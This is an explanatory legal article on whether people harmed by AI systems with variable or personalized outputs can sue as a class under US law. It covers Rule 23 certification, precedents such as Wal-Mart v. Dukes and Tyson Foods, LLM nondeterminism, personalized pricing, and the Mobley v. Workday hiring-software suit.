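# Class actions over AI systems whose outputs differ from user to user

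## What a class action requires and why AI outputs vary

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group. The result binds all members, even those who took no part, unless the rules let them opt out and they do. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), American law treats this as an exception to the usual rule that a lawsuit covers only its named parties. Courts allow the exception because it spares them from trying the same dispute many times and makes small claims worth bringing.

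Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen applicants, insurers use it to help decide claims, and huge numbers of people talk to the same few chatbots, so one faulty system can wrong many people in the same or nearly the same way. Differences between their cases can make a class action difficult, because for most damages claims a US court will let people sue as a class only if the questions they share outweigh the questions particular to each person. AI systems often treat similar people differently, and a chatbot may give two different answers to the same question on the same afternoon.

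### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, adopted in 1937 and substantially amended in 1966, governs class actions in federal court. A suit begins as a proposed class action and can proceed for the whole group only if the judge certifies it. The plaintiffs must show with evidence that the suit meets the rule's requirements. Winston & Strawn's *Class Actions* (2024), a law firm's guide for defendants, treats defeating certification as effectively a victory, because the case then usually ends in a small individual settlement.

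Every class must meet four threshold requirements in Rule 23(a). The class must be so large that joining every member individually would be impracticable, and more than 40 people is generally enough. Members must share at least one common question, meaning one with the same answer for all of them, and since *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) that answer must help resolve the case. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the other members' claims. The named plaintiffs and their lawyers must also represent the other members adequately, without conflicts of interest.

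The case must then fit one of the categories in Rule 23(b). Plaintiffs who want the court to order a change in behavior can use 23(b)(2), which covers a defendant who has acted on grounds that apply generally to the class. Civil rights suits are the standard example, and job applicants seeking to stop an employer from using a biased screening program could also try it. Under 23(b)(2), plaintiffs need not show that common questions outweigh individual ones, and class members have no automatic right to notice or to opt out, but the category does little for people who want compensation.

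Most damages classes are brought under Rule 23(b)(3), which also requires that common questions predominate over questions affecting only individual members, and that a class action be superior to other ways of resolving the dispute. To decide superiority, judges consider how strongly members would want to control their own cases, what litigation already exists, and whether the court could manage a class trial. A bereaved family has more reason to want its own lawyer and trial than someone overcharged by $30.

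The leading account of predominance is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor*. Asbestos companies and plaintiffs' lawyers had negotiated a settlement on behalf of an enormous class of people exposed to the companies' products. The trial judge found predominance in the members' shared exposure and their shared interest in prompt, fair payment. The Supreme Court rejected both grounds. Members had encountered different products, in different ways and for different lengths of time. Some were not ill, while others had lung cancer or mesothelioma. Their smoking histories differed, which complicated the question of what had caused each illness, and different state laws governed their claims. The Court held that the test for predominance is whether a class is "sufficiently cohesive to warrant adjudication by representation." It accepted that shared exposure might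 count as a common question but called the predominance requirement "far more demanding."

AI plaintiffs face a similar problem to the asbestos plaintiffs in *Amchem*, because users of the same chatbot had different conversations, for different lengths of time, and many came to no harm. But the U.S. Supreme Court also wrote in *Amchem* that certain consumer fraud, securities fraud and antitrust cases meet the test readily, and it urged caution chiefly where individual stakes are high and members differ greatly. Class members need not have identical losses, provided the plaintiffs can offer a workable method for calculating damages across the class.

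Under Rule 23(c)(4), a court can certify an issue class, which covers only particular issues. One jury could decide, for example, whether a system was defective, and each member would then prove injury and loss separately. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the whole claim must first pass the predominance test or only the issue to be certified. Even in courts that apply the test only to that issue, each member still has to pay to prove injury and loss.

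Some workplace claims follow a different procedure, the collective action. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law, lets employees sue on behalf of others who are "similarly situated," and federal age discrimination claims use the same process, according to Mondaq's *Certification Crossroads*. Each worker must opt in, so the result does not bind anyone who ignores the notice. There is no predominance test. Plaintiffs took this route in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software. Courts disagree about how much similarity workers must show before a judge allows notice to potential members. The drug maker Eli Lilly described a four-way split among the appeals courts when it asked the Supreme Court for review, and the justices declined in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Won’t Review Opt-In Test in Age Bias, Wage Class Suits* (2026). In February they also turned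 down a petition from the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel that raised the same question, listed in SCOTUSblog's *Cracker Barrel Old Country Store, Inc. v. Harrington* (2026).

### Claims that cost more than they can win

Why not simply let everyone sue alone? For most people the arithmetic forbids it. Suppose an AI system cost each of 20,000 customers $400, that the plaintiffs have an even chance of winning, and that proving the fault takes $150,000 in expert analysis and document review. One customer suing alone would spend $150,000 for an expected return of $200. Lawyers call this a negative-value claim. The 20,000 together have an expected return of $4 million against the same $150,000, and the case already breaks even at 750 members. (A real class action has further costs, such as notifying the members, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.)

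Even large claims about AI can have negative value because they are expensive to prove. A rejected job applicant with an $80,000 claim and the same even odds of winning has an expected return of $40,000, far below the cost of having an expert analyze the software. Four such applicants sharing one expert would expect to recover slightly more than the analysis costs.

The main complaint against class actions follows from the same arithmetic. If the 20,000 customers had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, their claim would still have an expected value of $800,000, and the company would risk losing $8 million. Many defendants would rather settle. The Congressional Research Service lists this pressure to settle weak claims among the risks of class actions, along with lawyers who put their own fees ahead of their clients' recovery. Certification therefore matters to both sides well before anyone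 has proved anything, and defendants have good reason to look for differences among the class members.

### Why one system gives different answers

AI systems supply plenty of differences, and they come from several places. Some come from deliberate chance. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose an insurer's assistant has written "This treatment is" and has only three candidates for the next word:

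| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| covered | 60% | 78% |
| excluded | 30% | 20% |
| unclear | 10% | 2% |

Each figure in the right-hand column is the left-hand probability raised to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then divided by the sum of the results. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, with a sum of 0.46. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely word more likely. Two customers who send exactly the same question would get different words on this draw 54% of the time at temperature 1 and about 35% of the time at temperature 0.5. A real reply takes hundreds of draws, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference can grow.

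Random variation of this kind has limits, because the answers vary around a center that an expert can measure. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on a set of healthcare judgments, putting each judgment to each configuration ten times. The median model gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question.

At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer, "at least theoretically," as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why answers still vary in practice. Computers round numbers, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. A computer that adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number returns 0, but it returns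 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes the order of the additions, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. According to a forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company's engineers sent one prompt 1,000 times to a standard server and got 80 different completions, but got only one from a version with the batch effect removed.

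A more recent paper, Suzuki's *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), measured how often commercial models changed their verdicts when given the same prompt repeatedly. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement, answering satisfied, not satisfied, or cannot determine. Each of 14 deployments (seven models, each through two access routes) received the same 70 prompts five times a day on two days, at the most deterministic settings it allowed. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one prompt. On the first day, the average chance that two identical requests got different verdicts ranged from zero to about 14% across deployments.

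Most of that did not test temperature zero, since eight deployments rejected the setting and four ignored it. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did run at zero, and its verdict changed on 4 of 70 prompts through one route and on none through the other. Suzuki also ran an open model on a dedicated server and switched only the batch effect on and off. The full text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict on 5 with the effect on, and neither varied with it off. Suzuki works for a firm whose reproducible system the paper presents, and so has some interest in the contrast, but that test changed one thing on one machine and the result is hard to explain any other way.

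The gap between 58 and 5 matters for litigation because wording is far less stable than decisions. A plaintiff who complains about a denial faces much less random variation than one who complains about what a chatbot wrote before the denial.

The instability affects people with close cases, whose answers depend partly on chance, while people with clear cases get the same answer every time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise mattered for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for tokens near 0 or 1. *M-GATE* (2026) similarly describes the variation left at temperature zero as confined to the few items on which the model is nearly tied between answers.

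Outputs also differ for reasons other than chance. Users phrase things in their own way, and a chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far. Some products also store facts about a user and feed them into later conversations. Small changes in wording can make outputs vary much more. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that one small model at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompt stayed identical and in 57% when it was altered. The models tested were older, so the gap between these rates is a better guide to current models than the rates themselves.

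The developer may also replace the model more than once under the same product name during the several years a class can cover. Outsiders may not be able to see a change. In Suzuki's experiment, one Google model gave the same verdicts every time within each day, but a few verdicts differed from one day to the next even though the model's listed name stayed the same. Defendants already raise differences over time in suits over ordinary products. According to Winston & Strawn, Toyota's lawyers argued in a suit over an alleged car defect that what the company could have disclosed differed by purchase date. The case settled before the judge ruled.

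Finally, the business that deploys a model chooses the instructions, documents and settings around it. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested a model on 30 questions about contracts, asking each question three times under each of four request configurations. Repeated answers under the same configuration agreed, but switching between configurations changed as many as 24 of 90 paired answers. Customers of two insurers that license the same model but set it up differently are not really dealing with the same system.

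### Randomness and personalization

These sources of variation fall into two groups that the law may well treat differently. Nondeterministic output differs even when the input is the same, while personalized output differs because the system used the person's own data, history or wording. Many of the systems in the court cases vary only in the second way. For example, a conventional program that scores job applications will usually return the same score for the same application. Chatbots vary in both ways. One customer's history might make the word "covered" 80% likely and another's might make it 60% likely, and the software then picks a word at random using those probabilities.

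Personalization looks like the problem the Court warned about in *Amchem*, since the difference between two members' outputs comes from facts about the members. A defendant can argue that a user got a certain reply because of what that user typed, and that a fair trial has to examine that input. But these facts are usually in the company's logs, so a court could use them to sort members, or define a narrower class of people who received a particular kind of message.

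When outputs vary at random, no fact about the class members explains why one got a bad answer and another did not. This weakens the argument for separate trials, because a trial for one person would explain the difference no better than a trial for the group. For members with the same input, the odds of a bad answer are themselves a common question. But randomness also makes it hard to show what would have happened to a given person if the company had behaved lawfully, since running the system again may produce a different answer. It also leaves people in the class who never got a bad answer. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under Supreme Court precedent, a statutory violation is not enough by itself and every member who collects damages in federal court must have a concrete injury of their own, so someone eventually has to work out who was harmed.

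### When AI makes treatment more alike, and when less

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in 2026 that AI can both help and hinder class actions. It makes decisions more uniform when one system replaces many human decision-makers. The class in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* failed largely because managers across the company had used their own discretion. If a single algorithm had made those decisions, the plaintiffs could have tested it for bias once, for everyone. Similarly, landlords who used to set rents by hand or by calling competitors turned to software from RealPage, and tenants sued. The defendants replied that the software only made recommendations and that each landlord decided whether to follow them. Keeping a person involved in the decision can bring back differences that automation removed.

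The differentiating effect appears when AI replaces something uniform. If a brokerage replaces a brochure it printed for all its customers with a chatbot, no two customers receive quite the same description of a product. Wilf-Townsend notes that the class is no worse off if the chatbot replaced human brokers, whose descriptions also varied.

How much the variation in outputs matters depends on the legal claim, and in particular on whether it targets upstream conduct, meaning what a developer or deployer does once for everyone, or downstream output, meaning the answer or decision the system gives one person. Suppose a bank's chatbot described an account's fees to 50,000 customers, in different words each time. If the customers sue because the bank recorded their chats without permission, the differences in wording are irrelevant. If they sue because the chatbot misled them about the fees,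 a court may have to read each conversation and ask whether that customer believed it. If they sue because the bank instructed the chatbot to play the fees down, the instruction is common to all of them but its effect on each conversation is not, and judges could reasonably disagree about which matters more. The question in each of the real cases is therefore whether the variation is material to what the plaintiffs must prove.

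## When group averages can prove individual claims: Wal-Mart and Tyson Foods

When differences between class members matter to the claim, plaintiffs usually turn to statistics. Their expert studies a few hundred cases, and their lawyers ask the court to treat the result as true of thousands more. US courts have accepted this in some suits and rejected it in others. The leading cases concerned torture, asbestos, promotions and meatpacking, and none involved AI.

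### Trying a sample: Hilao and Cimino

The boldest method is to try a random sample of claims and apply the results to everyone else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, approved it in *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996). Victims of torture, killings and disappearances under the Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos, or their families, had sued his estate. The trial court drew 137 of 9,541 claims at random and sent them to a special master, a court-appointed official who helps find facts. The master judged 6 of the 137 invalid and recommended an amount for each of the rest. A jury largely accepted those figures. The trial court then gave every other claimant the average award for the same kind of abuse, reduced to account for the share of claims that were probably invalid.

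The estate objected that it never had a chance to contest the other 9,404 claims. The majority replied that the estate's real interest was in the total it had to pay, and a good sample gets that total about right.

Suppose 1,000 people sue, and a sample of 100 contains 40 valid claims worth $50,000 on average. The defendant owes 1,000 × 40% × $50,000, or $20 million. If the court splits that evenly, each person gets $20,000. The 400 people with valid claims each receive $30,000 too little, and the other 600 receive $20,000 they have no right to. In *Hilao* this error was fairly small because almost all the claims were valid. The error grows as the share of valid claims falls.

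Two years later the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down a similar plan in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries*. A federal court in Beaumont, Texas, had consolidated more than 3,000 asbestos cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Mass Trial Plan*. Two juries tried 160 sample cases covering five diseases (Fifth Circuit 1998). After a one-day hearing, the trial judge found the sample representative of about 2,128 remaining cases and applied the verdicts to them by disease (Fifth Circuit 1998).

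The appeals court found two faults. Texas law, which governed liability because the claims arose under state law, required each plaintiff to prove that the defendant's product had caused that plaintiff's illness. The Seventh Amendment also guarantees a jury trial in such cases, and no jury had considered the injuries of the 2,128 plaintiffs. The judges explicitly agreed with the dissent in *Hilao*. However, University of Texas School of Law's *Complex Litigation* notes that Judge Reynaldo Garza wrote separately to suggest that a better-designed plan could use sampling.

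### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

The Supreme Court took up the question in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women who worked or had worked for the retailer. Wal-Mart left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers in some 3,400 stores, and the women did not claim that it had a policy against promoting them. They argued that its strong corporate culture let bias influence the managers' choices, in violation of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. Title VII covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, meaning a practice that holds back one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended.

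Five justices found that the women did not share even one common question. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the central issue in a discrimination case is the reason for a particular decision, and the women were challenging millions of decisions. Without "some glue" holding the reasons together, a single trial could not establish why each woman's manager had passed her over.

The plaintiffs offered three kinds of evidence that the managers' decisions shared a common reason. A sociologist, William Bielby, testified that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to gender bias, but conceded that he could not say whether stereotypes affected 0.5% or 95% of its employment decisions. A statistician, Richard Drogin, compared promotions with the pool of available women in each region and found gaps that he attributed to discrimination. The majority answered that a few stores could produce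 a regional gap, and that even a gap in every store would not show that the managers had acted for the same reason. Finally, about 120 women gave accounts of discrimination, or one for every 12,500 class members, compared with about one for every eight in an earlier case that the government had won.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the class clearly shared a common question. Women filled 70% of the hourly jobs in the stores but 33% of the management jobs, and Wal-Mart had given managers everywhere the same uncontrolled discretion. In her view, whether that policy was unlawful had one answer for the whole class. She accused the majority of importing the predominance test into a threshold requirement that a single shared question should satisfy.

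The exception most relevant to AI, which the majority took from an earlier case, applies when an employer uses a biased test to evaluate everyone. A class of all the people whom the test might have hurt then clearly has a common question. Wal-Mart had no such test, and the majority observed that the point of leaving decisions to managers is to avoid a common standard. Software that scores every applicant in the same way is close to being a test in the literal sense.

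A language model that screens applicants is a harder case because it may score the same application differently on two occasions. Even so, one model working under one set of instructions looks more like a single biased supervisor than like thousands of independent ones. An expert with access to the system can also measure how often an applicant's sex changes the decision, a figure Bielby could not supply, by changing only the sex and running the application many times. The majority's objection to regional averages would still apply if many employers had set up the model differently, since a few of them might account for the whole gap.

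All nine justices agreed on the second half of the decision, which concerned back pay, the wages the women would have earned without discrimination. The women had sought it under Rule 23(b)(2), the category for court orders that change a defendant's behavior. The Court held that individual awards of this kind belong in a (b)(3) damages class.

The Supreme Court also rejected a plan for calculating back pay, which the Ninth Circuit had borrowed from *Hilao*. A court would try a sample of the women's claims, apply the success rate to the rest of the class, and multiply by the average award. Scalia called this "Trial by Formula." Title VII denies back pay to anyone whom the employer turned down for a lawful reason, so Wal-Mart had a right to offer that defense against each woman. Under the Rules Enabling Act, a procedural rule such as Rule 23 cannot take away that right. Legislatures and courts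 could still change liability law, for instance by adopting proportional liability, which makes a defendant pay for the total excess harm and divides the money among everyone who may have suffered it.

### Comcast and damages that fit the theory

Two years later, in *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), the Court considered how plaintiffs calculate damages. More than two million cable subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of breaking antitrust law by buying competing cable systems. They offered four explanations of how the purchases had raised prices, and the trial judge accepted only one, that the purchases had deterred companies from building rival networks. But the plaintiffs' economist had estimated damages of about $876 million by comparing actual prices with the prices he would expect if none of the four effects had occurred.

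The Court rejected the class by a vote of five to four. The majority held that a damages model must measure only the harm that comes from the theory of liability the class is pursuing. If a subscriber paid $100 a month and the economist's model put the competitive price at $88, the $12 difference would combine all four effects. The one surviving effect might account for $10 of it in one county and $2 in another, and the model could not separate that effect from the other three.

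The same mismatch could easily arise with AI. Customers might sue an insurer because its chatbot gave them outdated policy documents and because the insurer had instructed it to discourage claims. If a judge dismissed the complaint about the instruction, an estimate of everything the customers lost through the chatbot would no longer be usable, because it would include losses from the instruction. But these customers would have an advantage over the cable subscribers, who could not rerun the Philadelphia market with only one thing changed. An expert with access to the insurer's system could correct the documents, leave the instruction in place and see how the answers change.

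### Tyson Foods and the minutes nobody recorded

*Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) showed that class actions could still use sampling after *Wal-Mart*, which many lawyers thought had ended the practice. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa had to put on and take off protective gear, and Tyson did not pay them for all of that time. Federal law requires overtime pay after 40 hours a week, so each worker had to show that the unpaid minutes brought the week's total above 40 hours. Tyson had not kept records of those minutes, as OnLabor's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* explains.

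The plaintiffs' expert, Kenneth Mericle, therefore measured them. According to Orrick's *Supreme Court Affirms Class Certification and Judgment Predicated upon Representative Evidence*, Mericle made 744 videotaped observations for a class of 3,344 people. The averages were 18 minutes a day in the cut and retrim departments and 21.25 minutes in the kill department. A second expert added each worker's department average to that worker's timesheets.

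The averages could decide whether a worker had a claim. If a cut department worker's timesheet showed 39.5 hours over five days, adding the average of 18 minutes a day brought the week to 41 hours, including one hour of overtime. But if that worker really needed only 5 minutes a day, the week came to just under 40 hours and Tyson owed no overtime. Tyson argued that the times varied too much for an average to prove anything about one person.

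The jury awarded about $2.9 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to two in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy. The Court did so mainly because each worker could have used Mericle's sample in an individual suit, according to Justia's summary, *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). A court therefore could not exclude the sample merely because the workers sued as a class. Wage law already allowed workers to prove their hours with a reasonable estimate when their employer failed to keep the required records.

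Kennedy used the same test to explain *Wal-Mart*. A woman suing Wal-Mart alone could not have won by describing how other managers in other stores had treated other women. The meatpackers worked in the same plant, did similar work and were paid under the same policy, so a jury could reasonably believe that each had spent roughly the average time. If no reasonable jury could have believed that, the sample could not have proved their individual claims.

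The Court refused to approve or reject statistical evidence in general. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), its use depends on the purpose of the sample and the nature of the claim. The firm also noted that the Court had not settled how to keep money from class members who had lost nothing. This was a practical problem in *Tyson* because the jury awarded less than half of what the experts' figures implied. It evidently thought the averages were too high, and on lower averages some workers would never have reached 40 hours. The award was a single lump sum, so nobody could tell which workers those were. Chief Justice John Roberts raised this problem in a separate opinion and doubted that the trial court could find a way to pay only the injured workers.

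### Class members who lost nothing

Under *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), every class member who collects damages in federal court must have a concrete injury. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent the flag to outside businesses for 1,853 of them and kept it in its own files for the other 6,332. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, allowed damages only for the 1,853. It compared the others to people whose accuser wrote an insulting letter and never sent it. The same reasoning could apply to people whom an AI system has labeled a fraud risk if nobody acted on the label.

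The Court did not decide whether plaintiffs have to remove uninjured people before a judge certifies the class. The Ninth Circuit's answer in *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022) was fairly generous to plaintiffs. Buyers of canned tuna had accused the leading producers of fixing prices. Their economist used a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several influences on a price, to estimate an average overcharge of about 10%, and concluded that 94.5% of the buyers had overpaid at least once. The producers' expert replied that the method could demonstrate an overcharge for only 72% of buyers, and that a single average hid the difference between large retailers that bargain hard and small shops that cannot.

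The Ninth Circuit upheld the class. Following *Tyson*, it held that each buyer could have relied on the same regression in an individual suit, and that a jury should decide which expert to believe. It also refused to limit how many uninjured members a class may include. Instead, the judge must decide whether identifying those members would take so much individual inquiry that it would outweigh the common questions.

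Other appeals courts are stricter. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit refused to approve a class of railroad customers after the plaintiffs' own model found no overcharge for 2,037 of them, close to 13% of the class. The plaintiffs had no plan for deciding those claims without individual hearings. In 2018 the First Circuit, in Boston, rejected a class of drug buyers in which about 10% were probably uninjured. The share of uninjured people does not explain these results by itself, since the disputed share in *Olean* was larger. The *Olean* plaintiffs had a model that, if the jury believed it, covered nearly everyone, while the railroad customers' model showed no overcharge for specific, identified members of the class.

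The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a damages class may include uninjured people in *Labcorp v. Davis*, a suit by blind patients who could not use the check-in kiosks at a chain of medical laboratories. Some of the patients might never have wanted to use a kiosk. In June 2025, after hearing argument, the Court dismissed the case without deciding it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that federal courts may not certify such classes, because they inflate the possible award and force companies to settle. The appeals courts still disagree, so the outcome can depend on where the plaintiffs sue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit, where *Olean* applies.

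### Prices set for each customer

Personalized pricing will test all of these rules. Online stores can now use a shopper's browsing history, location, type of device and past purchases to estimate the most that shopper will pay, and set the price to match. Forster (2026), in *Personalized pricing lawsuits face uphill battle for class certification*, expects plaintiffs to struggle. They will argue that one algorithm set every price, as in a price-fixing conspiracy, where some courts have certified classes although each buyer lost a different amount. Defendants will reply that each customer saw a different price for reasons specific to that customer, and will cite the case of the 2,037 railroad customers. Forster is a partner at a corporate law firm, and the article predicts how judges will extend older cases, because courts had not yet decided many cases on personalized pricing when it was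 written.

A small example helps to test the prediction. Suppose a store would have charged everyone $50 if it had not personalized its prices.

| Customer | Price paid | Compared with $50 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $61 | $11 more |
| B | $55 | $5 more |
| C | $50 | the same |
| D | $42 | $8 less |

The four customers overpaid by $2 on average, but none of them overpaid by exactly $2. Customer D could not use the average in an individual suit, because D's receipt shows a saving, so under *Tyson* the class cannot use it for D either. But no one needs the average here because the store, unlike Tyson, has a record of every price. A computer can subtract $50 from each price, and the lawyers can limit the class to people who paid more than $50.

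The two sides will mainly dispute whether the store would have charged $50. If it would have charged $53, B lost only $2 and C came out ahead. That price is a common question because one economist can estimate it for everybody, but who belongs in the class depends on the answer. Plaintiffs would have to settle on a price, or at least a method for finding it, before they could say whom they represent.

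*Comcast* also requires the comparison to match the legal claim. If the store's only offense was to use location data without permission, the right comparison is the price the same algorithm would have offered each customer without those data. That price differs from person to person, but the software can still calculate it if the store has kept the old version and the data it used.

Claims of deception are much harder for a class. If customers say that the store hid the practice from them, a court may ask whether each one would have bought the item anyway. Forster cites a cigarette case in which the court found this kind of reliance "too individualized to admit of common proof." A law that forbids the practice itself would avoid that question, because liability would not depend on what any customer believed. Bills introduced in New Jersey in February 2026 would prohibit businesses from using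 consumers' personal data to set prices. Even then, customers who paid less than they otherwise would have could still have trouble collecting damages in federal court after *TransUnion*. Forster's pessimism seems well founded for deception claims, but too strong for overcharge claims against a store with complete records.

### A sample of chatbot conversations

The bank in our example instructed its chatbot to play down account fees when talking to 50,000 customers. Suppose the plaintiffs' experts read 500 randomly chosen conversations and find that the chatbot did so in 150 of them, or 30%. Whether the class may rely on that sample depends on what the sample is supposed to prove.

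One customer suing alone could probably use the sample to show that the bank's instruction had the effect the bank wanted, since that is a fact about the system. The same customer could not use it to prove having been misled. A 30% chance falls short of the usual "more likely than not" standard in civil cases, and the customer's own transcript is far better evidence. Under *Tyson*, then, the class could offer the sample to prove the instruction's effect, but not to prove that individual members were misled.

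The meatpackers' average was better evidence of each worker's claim because they all put on gear every day, and a jury could believe that their times clustered around 18 minutes. A conversation about fees either misled the customer or did not, so a 30% rate of misleading answers doesn't show which customers were misled. If the rate were 95%, the case would be much closer to *Tyson*, although the bank could still point to transcripts in which the chatbot had described the fees properly.

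If the bank had deleted its transcripts, the sample would fill a gap the bank created, as Mericle's sample filled the gap in Tyson's records. But the lenient rule on estimates comes from wage law, which requires employers to record hours. Customers would need a similar record-keeping duty in the law that governs the bank, or a judge willing to penalize the bank for destroying evidence.

A chatbot expert would also need to separate the sampled conversations by model version, by the bank's instructions at the time, and by what the customer had asked. Mericle similarly reported separate averages for different departments because their gear and routines differed. If the bank replaced the model in June, conversations from May are weak evidence of what the chatbot told customers in July. Someone who asked directly about monthly fees may have received a much franker answer than someone who asked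 which account was best.

If the transcripts survive, the plaintiffs could have software classify all 50,000 conversations. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (Salib 2022) argues that the Supreme Court's cases allow statistical proof when it is accurate for each person, which would favor this approach over an average, though scholars disagree about how much sampling *Tyson* permits. An expert could also use a transcript to produce a different kind of sample, by feeding one customer's own questions to the chatbot several hundred times, with and without the bank's instruction, and comparing the answers. Because that customer could use the results in an individual trial, the results meet the test in *Tyson* more easily than a survey of what the chatbot told other people.

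## Hiring software used by many employers: Mobley v. Workday

The Supreme Court was thinking of a single employer testing its own applicants when it wrote its exception for biased tests. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* want to apply the exception to software that thousands of employers use. Their case is the furthest along of all the disputes over whether people affected by an AI system can sue as a group. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, provisionally allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to proceed together. On March 9, 2027 she will hear arguments on whether to undo that decision and whether to certify much larger classes.

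Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed the suit in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied, according to PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site. Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but in July 2024 she ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had delegated part of applicant selection to its software.

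### What the tools do

Employers use Workday Recruiting to advertise jobs, collect applications and track applicants. They can also turn on AI features, three of which are now in dispute. Candidate Skills Match identifies the skills in a job posting and in an application, then reports how well they match. Its labels are "strong," "good," "fair," "low," "pending" and "unable to score," according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

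Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in April 2024. Spotlight also rates how well an application fits a job, but it uses more information, including location, years of experience and education. Fetch searches for current employees and previously rejected applicants who might suit a different opening. It can therefore disadvantage people who never applied for that opening, by not bringing up their old applications, and they would have no way of knowing.

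Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability, but other facts on a résumé can stand in for them. A graduation year reveals an applicant's approximate age. Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have signaled his race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' current staff, which Workday disputes. If most of a company's employees are under 40, software that looks for similar people may score older applicants lower.

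### Proving disparate impact for everyone at once

Mobley's age claim relies on disparate impact, so he does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. He must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for applicants over 40.

Suppose Candidate Skills Match labels 450 of every 1,000 younger applicants "strong" but only 300 of every 1,000 older ones. The labeling is the challenged practice, and the gap is the disadvantage it allegedly causes. To prove causation, an expert would have to rule out other explanations, such as older applicants applying for jobs that suit them less well. None of this requires evidence about any one applicant's career. Workday could defend the labels by showing that they rest on a reasonable factor other than age, but whether they do would probably also have much the same answer for every applicant.

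Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagreed in March 2026, HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit sides with the other two courts, the federal age claim will fail for all the applicants at once, because they share the same legal question.

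Private plaintiffs have also lost some government support for this kind of claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, backed Mobley's theory in 2024. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority.

### The order of May 16, 2025

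Lin provisionally certified a collective action, which people must opt in to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations." By this she meant that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software automatically rejected the applicant. She left the lawyers to work out whether a label such as "good" counts as a recommendation.

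Workday objected that it had no single policy toward all these people. Employers decide whether to turn the AI on, and Workday said that any effect of one feature would depend on who already worked at each company. Lin found a "unified policy" in the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. Applicants to employers that had left the AI off fell outside her definition. On the differences among the remaining employers, she wrote that in nearly every large disparate impact case the effect is stronger in some units than in others, and that statistics can still prove the net effect. She cited a suit against Costco in which some regions showed no evidence of bias.

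Workday also pointed out that the applicants had different qualifications and that some had received interviews or offers through its platform. Lin replied that being qualified is not one of the three things Mobley has to prove. The injury he alleges is having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without deserving the job. Qualifications could matter later, when individuals claim money. She suggested first holding a trial on whether Workday had broken the law and what it must change, then deciding damages in individual proceedings.

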